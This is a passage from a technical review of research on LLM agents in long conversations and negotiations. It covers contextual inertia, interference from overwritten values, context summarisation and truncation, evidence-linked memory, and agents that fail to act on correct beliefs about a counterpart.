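The first factor on the right does not include the conversation, so the formula assumes that a model that knows what the user wants will answer as though it had never seen its own earlier replies. That assumption is incompatible with contextual inertia. They also argue that, because users leave out essential information, larger models cannot solve the problem. In these tasks, though, the user has supplied all of it by the last turn.

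Whether an agent should take the other party's silence as agreement depends on who that party is and what they stand to gain.

### Two ways to train against inertia

Chen, Zhang and colleagues use a model's own single-message answers to correct its answers in conversation. Their method is called reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors. They collect conversations in which the model does worse than it does with all the information in one message, have it write several final answers to each and reward each answer by

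reward = correctness + α × anchor score

Correctness is 1 or 0, and α is a small constant. The anchor score measures how likely the original model would be to give the answer if it had received everything at once. The model learns to favour answers it would have given without the conversation.

They trained four small models on maths problems and tested them in two settings. In one, the user adds pieces as before. In the other, the user first gives a complete problem with some wrong values, then corrects them one at a time. The table compares the percentage of correct answers with that from ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correctness without the anchor.

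| Model | Pieces added: untrained | Ordinary training | With anchors | Values corrected: untrained | Ordinary training | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

The anchor improved on ordinary training by 4 to 8 points when the user supplied new pieces. When the user corrected earlier values, which is closer to an early inference that turns out to be wrong, the anchor added at most 2 points and lowered one model's score by 1.4. Most of the improvement on corrections came from rewarding correct answers. That is hard to do in negotiation because nobody can check during training what a real counterpart wanted, although a simulated one could have known preferences.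 But Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that training on the anchor alone, without checking correctness, worked nearly as well overall.

For a negotiating agent, the anchor might be its estimate of the supplier's priorities after reading all the supplier's messages and offers in one prompt. Training towards this estimate would help only if it were accurate. The models in the matrix games received the opponent's moves in one prompt and still updated too little, so training towards such answers could teach an agent to update too little as well.

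*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that act in an environment instead of answering a user, using eight environments that include a maze, a web shop and several games. When a model wrote its next response, each token attended unusually strongly to tokens at about the same position in its earlier responses, as if the model were using those responses as a template. Attention to its own responses grew as the history got longer, while attention to the environment's messages stayed about the same. Attention to earlier text doesn't prove that the text influenced the response, but the agents also performed worse with more history. Qwen3 8B averaged 54.4 out of 100 with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. For GPT-4o mini, the difference was just 1.4 points. Cutting the history also removes old observations, so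 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's own text.

Context preference learning is a training method that doesn't require anyone to know the right action. At each step, the model proposes one action after reading a long history and another after reading only recent rounds. Training then makes the second action more probable relative to the first. The method raised Qwen3 8B's average by 2 to 5 points, depending on how much history the agent kept, but changed Llama 3.1 8B's averages by less than a point.

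The method assumes that actions based on a short history are better. This is plausible in a maze, where the agent can see where it is now. In a negotiation, an offer from ten rounds ago may still be good evidence if the supplier's preference is fixed. An agent trained to act as if it had read only the latest rounds might drop a wrong first guess but also ignore evidence that could lead to a better one.

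### From a user to a counterpart

To conclude from these experiments that a negotiating agent will hold on to a wrong inference about the other side, we need four premises:

1. The agent commits to a view of the counterpart early.
2. That view, or the offers based on it, stays in the text the model rereads.
3. The model keeps following that text when later evidence contradicts it.
4. Nobody on the other side corrects the mistake.

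Agents are likely to commit to a guess early. On four of Laban and Hayashi's six tasks, models usually attempted an answer in the first turn. A negotiating agent has less freedom to wait than an assistant does, because it often has to answer an offer with a counteroffer. But it can make an offer without having a settled view of the supplier. For example, the buyer's agent could propose a low price with a late date just to see how the supplier's agent responds.

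Whether an agent's earlier guess about its opponent stays in the conversation history depends on the software. AgenticPay leaves the guess out but keeps the offers based on it. An agent has a legitimate reason to stand by those offers, since withdrawing them makes it look unreliable, but it can do so and still change its mind about what its opponent wants.

The evidence is thinnest on whether models keep following their own text against contrary evidence. In most of these tests, later messages add to earlier ones without contradicting them. For example, the user never said that no snowballs would melt; the model assumed it. In the correction test, where users did contradict themselves, all four untrained models scored higher than when users only added information. Contradiction might make revision easier, but the users announced each correction, so the result may not apply to the supplier's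 agent that keeps the date at day 60 without announcing anything. Abdurahman and colleagues found that agents that kept profiles of a partner adapted more slowly when the partner's behaviour changed without notice, but the agents' instructions to focus on dominant patterns may have contributed.

Agents may build on their own earlier guesses even when the other side doesn't share their goals. The environments that Wan and colleagues used don't share the agent's goal the way a user does, but agents in them still seemed to imitate their own earlier responses. A model that copies its earlier responses in a maze could also do so in a negotiation.

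A counterpart does differ from a user in its reasons for correcting a mistake. The simulated user wants the right answer but doesn't point out errors. A supplier will point out the errors that hurt it and may keep quiet about those that help. Suppose the buyer's agent believes that the supplier cares most about price, and the talks are heading for a deal at $100 and day 45. The supplier would score 0.5, compared with 0.82 for $92 and day 60, so it has good reason to explain that delivery matters more. The same belief can also work in its favour. If the buyer's agent sees a cut from $110 to $100 as a great sacrifice and accepts day 60 in return, the supplier scores 0.9 and the buyer only 0.4, so the supplier does better by saying nothing.

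Mistakes that survive a negotiation will tend to be those that benefit the counterpart. An agent that has learned from helpful users to take silence as agreement is badly prepared to catch them. If a supplier's agent would stay quiet whether a buyer's agent had guessed right or wrong, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not make the buyer's agent more confident in the guess.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to negotiations, because a score of 49% on programs and database queries measures whether an entire answer is correct, not how often an agent holds an outdated belief about someone's priorities. Li and colleagues' replay could measure this in a negotiation if the experimenters kept every offer but deleted the sentences in which the agent said what it thought the supplier wanted. The replay would still miss part of the harm because it keeps the supplier's messages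 fixed. In a real exchange, the supplier's agent reads the buyer's mistaken guess and can choose its next offer to exploit it.

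## What long histories and summaries do to later evidence

When a negotiation runs for weeks, an agent has more text to reread, and usually more of it is out of date. If the supplier's agent has quoted ten prices, nine of them no longer apply. The length of the history makes the current price harder to find, and the old prices add a separate problem because the agent can mistake one of them for the current price. A larger context window fits a longer history but doesn't remove the old prices.

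Psychologists call it proactive interference when outdated information makes it harder to recall current information. People experience it when they change a password and keep typing the old one.

### Asking only for the latest value

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, used a stream of paired words to test language models for proactive interference. In each pair, the key was a category, such as "visual art" or "landform", and the value was a word from that category, such as "Pollock" or "dune". Each new value for a key replaced the one before. The stream had 46 keys, and each key received between 3 and 400 values in shuffled order. The model then had to give the latest value of every key. The prompt named the keys before and after the stream.

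Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates. Each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points, whether from 10 to 20 values per key or from 100 to 200. The largest models started with perfect scores and still did fairly well at 400 values per key. All but one of the models in the next size group down fell to zero.

The text also grew with every update, to as many as 18,400 pairs, so Wang and Sun ran another test that held the length constant. Every key received 125 values in one version and 350 in another, and within each version only the number of keys the model had to report varied. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100% when it had to report two keys to less than 5% when it had to report all 46, a drop that length alone cannot explain.

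The same test suggests that old values alone don't confuse a model either. With two keys to report, Maverick had to ignore at least 124 old values for each, and it did so almost perfectly. The difficulty came from tracking many changing values at once. A buyer's agent haggling only over price and date has two values to track, so it should rarely lose track of the current offer. An agent negotiating a contract with dozens of terms is closer to the case that caused difficulty.

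Across 30 open models, larger models resisted interference better, but the size of the context window had no significant effect. Written reasoning improved the results in only one of four pairs of models. When Wang and Sun asked models to say where the answer would be, the models correctly placed it at the end of the text but were no better at retrieving it. These experiments ended in May 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

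Telling a model to forget also had little effect. When Wang and Sun inserted instructions to forget all previous updates to a key, accuracy at 100 updates per key rose by less than ten points, and the errors then clustered on the values just before the instruction. Training may work better than instructions. In *Learning to Forget*, Xie (2026) added a component that learns to suppress superseded entries. The model then recalled the latest value almost perfectly after up to ten updates, but this was shown only in a toy model with 793,000 weights.

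### Older values against newer ones

Newer information can also interfere with recall of older information. Psychologists call this retroactive interference, and in comparable memory experiments it is usually stronger in people than interference from older information. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, compared the two effects in language models by giving each model the same streams and asking for either the first value of every key or the latest. The streams had 46 keys with 3 to 300 values each, and 39 models produced complete results.

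All 39 models did worse overall when asked for a key's latest value than for its first. With three values per key, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it fell to 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. To compare models, Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's accuracy at every stream length into a score with a maximum of about 188.

| Model | First value | Latest value |
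|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| o3 | 185.8 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 162.5 | 124.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |

Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early text has an advantage because every later token can attend to it. That explanation applies to all the models they tested, since all were transformers, but Claude 4.5 Opus was nearly balanced between early and later text. Training or design must be able to remove most of the effect.

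Some of the difference may come from the layout of the streams rather than from interference. The 46 first values seem to come together as a block at the start, while the latest values are scattered through the shuffled updates, so a model would typically have to search back over about 200 pairs to collect all the latest ones.

Chattaraj and Raj also found that model size did not predict how well models recalled the latest values, which conflicts with Wang and Sun's result. But their sizes for commercial models are estimates, and they list GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano at the same 2.5 trillion weights. Wang and Sun compared only open models, so their result is more reliable on this point.

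More than 97% of the wrong answers in the two conditions contained no sign of doubt. When models got the latest value wrong, they gave an earlier value of the same key 56% of the time and no value 42% of the time. A principal reading the output could notice a missing value, but an old price would look the same as a current one.

The two studies differ on which old value replaces the latest one. In Wang and Sun's tests, errors at low loads tended to be values from just before the latest. At high loads, many errors were words that had never appeared, and a persistent share came from the first few updates. Chattaraj and Raj found that errors at the lowest load came mostly from the start of the sequence, that errors at high loads averaged near the middle, and that invented values were rare throughout. The position matters for early inferences because a model that recalls the supplier's third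 price instead of its fifth is wrong about the current offer but has not gone back to its first impression.

### What a list of overwritten values leaves out

In both experiments, an old value is worthless once a new one arrives, but an old offer in a negotiation is still evidence. The supplier's current offer is $102 and day 60. An agent that remembered only this would have no reason to think that delivery matters to the factory, because the evidence for that is that the price fell four times while the date never moved. An agent could therefore always know the current offer and still never revise its view of the supplier. Another agent might mix up $104 and $106 but correctly infer that delivery is the supplier's priority.

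The lists are more like a negotiation in which the supplier's priority changes and a later statement largely replaces the earlier one. The models in DToM-Track recalled a character's current belief much better than the earlier one. This looks like the opposite of proactive interference, but those conversations contained only one announced change, and models also did well on the latest values in Chattaraj and Raj's streams when each key had only three values.

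The supplier's five offers on two terms contain ten values, far too few to cause trouble in these tests. If each side made thirty offers on ten terms, the history would contain 600 values, and the agent would also have to keep the two sides' positions apart. Lengthening each value from one word to ten also reduced accuracy, which fell below 40% with 20 values per key in every model Wang and Sun tested. But they made the longer values by joining unrelated words, and a contract clause may be easier for a model to recall because it has a meaning.

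### What a summary can carry

Software can reduce both length and interference by replacing old turns with a summary. A good summary of the supplier's offers would give the current price without listing all the old ones. But the summary becomes the agent's only evidence about the turns it replaces.

Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe summarising as a chain: the true state of affairs influences the history, and the history determines what goes into the summary. They call what an agent can conclude from the summary alone its "summary-induced belief". Applied to the supplier, the chain implies

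P(priority | history, summary) = P(priority | history)

The summary adds no information about the supplier for an agent that already has the whole history. If the factory's debt appears in the summary but nobody mentioned it in the exchange, the model that wrote the summary has added an assumption. An agent that reads only the summary can't tell that assumption from something the supplier's agent said.

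A summary may still help a model use the information it has. Liu and colleagues report results on questions whose evidence is spread among irrelevant documents. A 7-billion-parameter model designed for a million-token context window scored 62% on 7,000 tokens of text and 0% on 896,000. A model of the same size, trained to read the text in pieces and keep a running summary, scored 74% at the longer length. The summary can't have contained more information than the full text, but the model could find what it needed in the summary.

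A summary can keep an early conclusion but lose the strength of the evidence for it. Suppose a summary states, "The supplier puts price first." The software might have written this after the single opening message, when the odds were 4 to 1, or after three independent reports from people at the factory, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, when the odds were 64 to 1. The supplier then makes its four offers, each favouring delivery by 2 to 1, which together divide the odds for price by 16. The odds are then 4 to 1 for delivery in the first case and 4 to 1 for price in the second.

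| Evidence behind the sentence | Odds for price before the offers | Odds after the offers | Probability of "price first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Three independent reports | 64 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

An agent with only the summary can't tell whether its probability should now be 20% or 80%. If it knew the two histories were equally common, its best option would be to average the two starting probabilities, 80% and 98.5%, and then update on the offers. It would end up at 34%, which is too high for one history and too low for the other.

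Adding the odds to the summary would solve this particular problem. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) describes an agent's memory as an attempt to maintain a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything in the history that matters for the next decision. If the supplier's preference is fixed and the agent is deciding only between price and delivery, the odds are a sufficient statistic, so a very short summary can keep everything the agent needs.

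The odds are no longer enough if the agent has to reconsider its evidence. Suppose it learns that the three reports all came from one person repeating the same rumour. The reports should then count as one, and the odds should fall from 64:1 to 4:1. An agent that had recorded only "64:1" would not know what to remove. It also could not test a new hypothesis, such as a factory that wants payment in advance, because the odds compare only price and delivery.

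A summary can also make an agent count the same evidence twice. Suppose the software summarises the opening message as "The supplier puts price first" but also leaves that message in the transcript. An agent that treats them as separate evidence starts at 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The four offers then bring it to even odds, or 50%, when the right answer is 20%. This calculation shows the effect of the mistake if an agent makes it. The experiments on summaries described below measured actions and task success, so they do not establish how often models make it.

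Repeated summarising can make the loss worse. Du calls this "summarization drift" and illustrates it with a hypothetical agent that handles 50 interactions a day. After a week, its 350 turns have been compressed at least three times, and a rare but important instruction from the first day may have disappeared. Similarly, in a negotiation, if the supplier's agent mentioned only once that its production lines were full for eight weeks, a summary could easily omit that remark, even though it might be better evidence than all the later haggling.

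Training a model to write clearer summaries could also make it overconfident. Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for writing summaries that left it less uncertain when it used them to answer a question. When the question asked for the final answer, accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.5% for training that rewarded only correct final answers. They suggest this low-uncertainty reward may have encouraged the model to be confident before it had enough evidence. When the question instead asked about progress and missing information, accuracy rose to 83.0%.

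These differences are small and come from one model at one text length. Such a reward may also cause trouble in negotiation, because a summary that flatly states the wrong priority leaves little uncertainty and so would score well on clarity. Only the part of the reward based on the final result could correct it, and it is hard to score a deal against a trade that neither agent proposed.

### How new turns lose influence

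*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether summarising weakens the effect of recent events. The tests used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by sending commands to simulated apps. The language model MiniMax-M3 acted as the agent and wrote the summaries. Whenever the history exceeded a set budget, the software replaced older turns with an updated summary.

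At decision points after each summary, the researchers gave the agent four versions of the past. One was the full history. The other three started with the previous summary and either added the new turns word for word, folded them into an updated summary, or left them out. For each version, the researchers sampled 24 possible next actions and measured how far the resulting probabilities were from those with the full history, on a scale from 0 (the same probabilities) to 1 (no overlap).

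| What happened to the new turns | Distance from behaviour with the full history |
|---|---|
| Kept word for word | 0.149 |
| Folded into the summary | 0.233 |
| Left out | 0.289 |

Leaving out the new turns increased the distance by 0.140 compared with keeping them. Including them in the summary avoided only 0.056 of that increase, or about 40%. That percentage is rough, because distances of this kind don't have to add up, but the new turns evidently had less influence after the software summarised them.

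A summary could protect an early inference about a supplier in this way. The old summary states that price comes first, and the four offers that should change that conclusion reach the agent only as a few words in the next summary. But Min and colleagues measured how far the agent's actions moved and did not test whether they moved towards an older conclusion. They also acknowledge that the experiment does not fully separate information the summary left out from information it kept but the agent failed to use. The apps had no preferences to infer, so the result shows a loss of influence but does not show that the agent held a mistaken belief about another party.

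The researchers also compared summaries with truncation, which drops the oldest turns. On 147 tasks, truncation did as well as summarising or slightly better with budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. With the tightest budget, however, summaries scored 72.8% and truncation 42.2%. Both methods did worse than keeping the full history.

Truncation had an advantage in AppWorld because an agent can ask an app for the same information again. The buyer's agent could ask the supplier's agent to repeat what it said in the first week, but the supplier's agent might give a different answer. Truncation should therefore do more harm in a negotiation than it did in AppWorld.

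The comparison also depends on the model and the tasks. The following percentages of successful runs come from a separate set of 168 tasks, with a budget of 4,096 tokens.

| History the agent received | MiniMax-M3 | Kimi K2.7 Code |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7 | 82.7 |
| Oldest turns dropped | 63.7 | 58.3 |
| Ordinary summary | 71.4 | 46.1 |
| Summary with improved instructions | 77.1 | 84.5 |

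The ordinary summary used instructions from OpenClaw, a software framework for agents. With MiniMax-M3, it did better than truncation, although truncation had been competitive at about the same budget on the earlier tasks. With Kimi K2.7 Code, truncation did better, so a designer can't assume that either method is always safer.

Min and colleagues produced the improved instructions by comparing summaries at the points where the software compressed the history. They restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for a few steps, using either the original history or a candidate summary. They judged a summary worse if it led to more failed or repeated actions. A model then read 12 pairs of better and worse summaries and rewrote the instructions. With the new instructions, Kimi K2.7 Code scored slightly higher than it did with the full history, so compression doesn't have to produce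 poor summaries.

This method would be harder to apply to negotiation because it relies on visible errors. Suppose a poor summary leads the buyer's agent to offer more money for an early delivery, when a better summary would have led to a better offer. The offer is still valid and may not repeat an earlier action, so a count of failed and repeated actions would miss the mistake. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss errors that cause no visible failure.

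### Keeping the evidence within reach

An agent could carry forward a short conclusion and still look up the evidence for it. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that works this way. At each step, the agent reads a compact list of its task's constraints, the facts and hypotheses it currently accepts, and the work it has finished or still has to do. An archive outside the prompt stores every action and its result as a numbered record. Facts, hypotheses and pieces of work on the list can include the numbers of the records that support them.

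Zheng and colleagues illustrate the system with an agent that looks for the cause of a software failure. At step 6, it finds evidence that a configuration may be responsible. It records that hypothesis with a link to the evidence, changes the configuration and marks the work as complete. The original evidence then leaves the prompt. If a test fails at step 24, or the agent decides to reopen the work, the system can bring the evidence back so that the agent can reconsider its diagnosis.

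A test of the idea ran a DeepSeek model three times on each of 150 software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In a restricted version of the system, links could bring back evidence only for conclusions and work that were still active. The full version could also bring back the evidence behind completed work when something called it into question. The full version had an average success rate of 86.9%, compared with 80.0% for the restricted version, and used almost the same number of tokens. In each run, the full version solved 14 or 15 tasks that the restricted one did not, and failed on 4 that the restricted one solved.

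A keyword search through the archive reached 83.3%, about halfway between the two. Links to evidence therefore seem useful, but some of the benefit may come just from finding old records more easily. The old evidence that the full system recovered was on average 18.5 steps back, so a window of the last few turns would usually have missed it.

Such links would help with both summary problems in the supplier example. If the agent's notes listed "price first" with a link to message 1, it could look up the message and see that the conclusion rested on a single sentence. It would then start from 4 to 1 instead of 64 to 1. If the same message appeared in both the transcript and a summary, the agent could tell from its number that it was one piece of evidence. The agent would still have to judge what the message was worth, because the software checks that a cited record exists but not that it supports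 the conclusion.

The harder problem in negotiation is deciding when to recheck the evidence. A failed test clearly signals that a software agent should revisit its diagnosis. The supplier's agent sends no such signal when it lowers the price but keeps the date fixed. A rejected offer is a weak signal because rejections are normal in bargaining, and a mediocre deal that both sides accept gives no signal at all. An agent that has already missed contrary evidence is unlikely to reconsider its conclusion on its own. A fixed rule could help, such as checking the evidence about the supplier's priorities after every third offer, but Zheng and colleagues did not test their system in negotiations.

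### When removing old turns helps

Losing part of a history can sometimes help an agent revise an early inference, because the lost part may contain a wrong guess. In one run of the software-repair tasks, Zheng and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model succeeded 68% of the time with its full history and 84% with only recent turns. The shorter history may have helped by removing misleading conclusions or by making the remaining text easier to use. The result also depends on the task. On AppWorld, a MiniMax model succeeded 84.4% of the time with its full history, but 71.0% and 62.6% with two earlier compression methods.

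Wang and Sun found a way to reduce the influence of old values without deleting them. Before the last 120 updates, they inserted a fake exchange in which a user asked for the current values and an assistant gave made-up answers. A new user message then announced another set of updates. Models did much better with this break. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, did as well with 150 updates per key as it had with 30 to 45 without it.

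This trick works when the task is to find the latest value, because everything before the break is irrelevant. In a negotiation, it would reduce the influence of old evidence as well as old guesses. Contextual inertia is a reason to remove an agent's old remarks about the supplier, but not the supplier's old offers.

In the supplier example, losing early history can help or hurt the agent. Suppose the software drops the opening message and the first price cut, along with everything the buyer's agent wrote about them. The agent starts again from even odds, and the three remaining offers give odds of 8 to 1 for delivery, so it assigns an 11% probability to "price first". The full evidence warrants 20%, so the agent is somewhat overconfident, but it has dropped its wrong guess and can propose the right trade.

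If the early turns had instead contained three independent reports that the supplier cared most about price, the full evidence would warrant 80%. The agent would still end up at 11%, having abandoned a sound inference. A summary that kept only "The supplier puts price first" would carry the opposite risk, because it would preserve the conclusion even if the evidence for it was weak. Without the early turns, the agent can't tell whether it was right to keep or drop the conclusion.

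## Knowing better without acting on it

Suppose the buyer's agent has weighed the supplier's four offers correctly and now gives "price first" a probability of only 20%. It may still offer more money for an earlier date, as it did when it believed the opposite. The belief-action gap is the difference between what an agent's beliefs justify and what it does.

Anyone who sees only the offers would think the agent had failed to change its belief. An agent that still believes "price first" and one that no longer does can make the same offers and end up with the same contract at $100 and day 45. Clearer evidence about the supplier would help only the agent with the outdated belief.

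An agent's failure to make a good offer doesn't prove that its belief is outdated either. As calculated earlier, even an agent that assigns a 67% probability to "price first" should propose $92 and day 60 early in the talks. If it never does, it is failing to act on its current belief, whether or not that belief is outdated.

One way to separate the two faults is to tell an agent what the other side wants. If its offers are still poor, the cause can't be a mistaken belief about the other side's priorities.

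### Telling an agent the other side's priorities

Cosentino and colleagues did this in their car negotiations over ten terms. Qwen3-235B played both sides, with 100 negotiations in each of four conditions. An informed agent received a list that sorted the other side's preferences into critical, important and flexible, along with advice to use the critical items as leverage and never to concede anything without getting something in return. In the scores below, 0 means an agent would do equally well by walking away, and 1 is its ideal contract.

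| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller's agent was informed, its score fell by 0.044 and the buyer's rose by 0.069. The seller's loss could be due to chance, since each average has a standard error of almost 0.02. In a replication with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer's score rose by 0.070 and the seller's fell by only 0.016. But an agent that used the list well should have scored higher, and neither model did as the seller.

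The averages appear to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If we count every failed negotiation as a zero, informing Qwen's seller lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 and barely changes the buyer's, from 0.57 to 0.56. By this measure, the information hurt the seller more than the table suggests and didn't help the buyer. With DeepSeek-R1, the failure rate hardly changed, so the buyer's gain remains.

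The informed sellers used what they knew, and their offers tended to move towards what they believed the buyer wanted. DeepSeek's buyers also conceded what they believed the seller wanted, but Qwen's buyers held it back.

The supplier example shows how acting on a correct belief can go wrong. Suppose the supplier's agent learns that the pump maker cares most about price. It could offer $92 on condition that the date stays at day 60, which would give the supplier a score of 0.82. If it cuts the price to $92 without that condition and later agrees to day 45 as well, the supplier scores 0.42, less than the 0.5 it would get from the deal in the middle.

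Cosentino and colleagues tried to measure this turn by turn. They identified the turns on which an agent's offer moved in a direction it believed the other side preferred, and calculated how much the same offer improved the agent's own most important terms:

own gain = average of (preferred direction × change in the offer)

The direction is +1 if the agent wants more of something and −1 if it wants less. On turns with a concession, the agent's own gain was usually close to zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

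This measure makes ordinary haggling look worse than it is. If a seller lowers its price and the buyer then raises its bid, the seller has gained something for its concession, but the gain appears in the buyer's offer, not the seller's. The final contracts are better evidence. When the two sides wanted different options on terms such as the car model, interior or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior got about the same price as sellers who got their choice, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

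In the 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price also closely followed the first price anyone proposed and was only weakly related to how much weight the buyer or the seller put on price. The opening prices weren't randomized, so the correlation may exaggerate their influence. But each agent's prompt included its own preferences, so it didn't have to infer them. Part of the problem therefore has nothing to do with beliefs about the other side.

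In a further experiment, agents had to plan each trade before making an offer, naming a term they would concede, a term they wanted in return, and the resulting package. The researchers measured how far each deal was from the nearest contract that neither side could improve without making the other worse off. For informed agents, the average distance was 0.053 without the plans and 0.058 with them, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. Uninformed agents did no better with plans, and DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear gain.

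One exchange suggests why. The buyer's agent proposed a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 allowance on the buyer's old car. The seller's agent offered free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each plan made sense by itself, but the seller's plan cancelled the increase in the allowance that the buyer's plan was meant to secure.

Information made deals more efficient. The distance was 0.084 when neither side was informed and 0.053 when both were. The information therefore benefited the two principals together, though it didn't reliably benefit the one whose agent had it.

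The instructions may account for some of the concessions. They said that making a deal was important and that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none, and from turn 16 they urged both agents to converge. But Qwen's buyers had the same instructions and still held back, so the instructions can't explain why its sellers conceded so much more.

### What the accuracy score leaves out

The car negotiations can't show whether agents withdraw wrong early beliefs, because the belief score at each turn covered every term the agent had mentioned up to then. A language model read each agent's reasoning and listed what the agent thought the other side wanted. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important terms and the right direction. The informed agents' rise past 0.7, mentioned earlier, is clearer for buyers than for sellers.

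A cumulative accuracy score can rise even if the agent never revises a belief. Suppose an agent's only belief at turn 2 is that the seller cares about colour, which is wrong, and by turn 10 it has added four correct beliefs about other terms. Its accuracy has risen from 0 to 0.8, but it may still hold the first belief.

The informed agents could also see the list at every turn, so they had no early inference to revise. Their results are good evidence that a correct belief isn't enough to get a good deal, but they don't measure how often agents hold on to a wrong belief.

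### Better moves left unplayed

In their matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues used a probe to recover each model's belief about the opponent's strategy, then worked out which move would have the highest payoff if that belief were right. Across three open models, always choosing that move would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

That percentage may overstate the gap. The comparison used the probabilities a model gave to each move, so a model that chose the better move 90% of the time would still count as falling short. Sobotka and colleagues report that the conclusion holds when they use only the model's most probable move. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B covered 34.4% of the distance from random play to the best possible play, and acting on the decoded belief would have captured 96.2% of the remaining improvement. The researchers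 found the same pattern for the beliefs that models stated in words.

One cause was Llama's preference for the letter A. When A was the best move, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was best. Listing B first didn't change this. Someone who saw only the moves might conclude that the model had misread its opponent.

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the internal beliefs influenced the model's moves by changing those beliefs while leaving the prompt the same. They added the probe's weights to the model's internal state, which pushes it towards a different belief about the opponent. They then compared the model's play with its play against an opponent that actually fit the new belief. In the matrix games, the change brought the model's play closer to this comparison in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss in poker,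 the result was about chance. It was also about chance in The Chameleon, probably because the method of reading beliefs there was cruder.

The beliefs therefore affect the moves, but not reliably. A model may also draw on a richer representation of its opponent that the probe only partly captures. The payoff comparison doesn't depend on this, because the information was available in the model whether or not the model used it in that form.

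Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves considerably, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

Newer models do better in the simplest games. Playing the best response to its own stated beliefs would have raised GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in 8.5% of games with two possible moves and 28.1% of games with three. A contract with ten terms allows far more than three moves, so the two-move result is a poor basis for trusting an agent in a negotiation.

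### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

If models can hold a correct belief without acting on it, testing their beliefs may be a poor way to predict their behaviour. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are "broken" for this reason. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. The tests come from psychology and mostly measure prediction. This is reasonable for people, because we expect someone who can predict a partner to act on the prediction. They argue that we can't assume this of language models, whose explanations often have little to do with how they reached an answer. High scores on these tests therefore don't establish that a model can adapt to a partner.

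They measure adaptation by regret, the reward an agent misses by not playing the best response to its partner:

regret = sum over all rounds of (best possible reward − reward received)

In a 2024 experiment, Llama 2 70B played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win was worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Regret was the average shortfall per round from winning every time, which is 1 for random play. The model predicted its partner's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.971. Playing the best response to its own predictions would have reduced that to 0.048. Llama 2 70B is now several generations old, so the figures are useful only for showing that a model can predict a partner's moves well without acting on those predictions.

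Some of this gap may come from how the researchers obtained the predictions. They had the model continue a written record of the game, and a text predictor can continue a run of "Rock" without having a belief it could use for anything else. When they posed the same task to the model Mixtral as a question, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%, and the gap between its actual regret and the regret it could have achieved by acting on its predictions shrank.

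Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.238 per round even when its prompt included the partner's actual next move, so it didn't have to predict anything. A simple learning algorithm had a regret of 0.083 per round, although it had to discover both the payoffs and the partner's habits by playing.

Agents can also act better than their predictions imply. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 predicted its partner's move correctly only 63.7% of the time, but its regret was just 0.074, compared with 0.544 if it had followed its own predictions. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Llama chose the best response most often, 94% of the time, in the condition where its belief about the opponent's type was hardest to recover. Judging an agent only by its stated beliefs can therefore underrate it as well as overrate it.

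One objection is that game theory recommends playing the three moves equally often against an unknown opponent, because nobody can exploit that strategy. Riemer and colleagues reply that the strategy protects against the worst opponent but does poorly against the actual one, and that agents will mostly deal with people and imperfect agents. The objection is stronger in negotiation, where a counterpart may try to exploit an agent that adapts predictably. But caution can't explain why a model would fail to beat a move it has correctly predicted.

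Riemer and colleagues also accept that prediction is enough when a model only advises a person who then decides, and they point out that some prediction errors matter more than others. A buyer's agent that is wrong about six minor terms can still propose the best trade if it is right that the supplier needs a late date. So even a model that acted consistently on its beliefs could bargain better or worse than one would expect from its accuracy.

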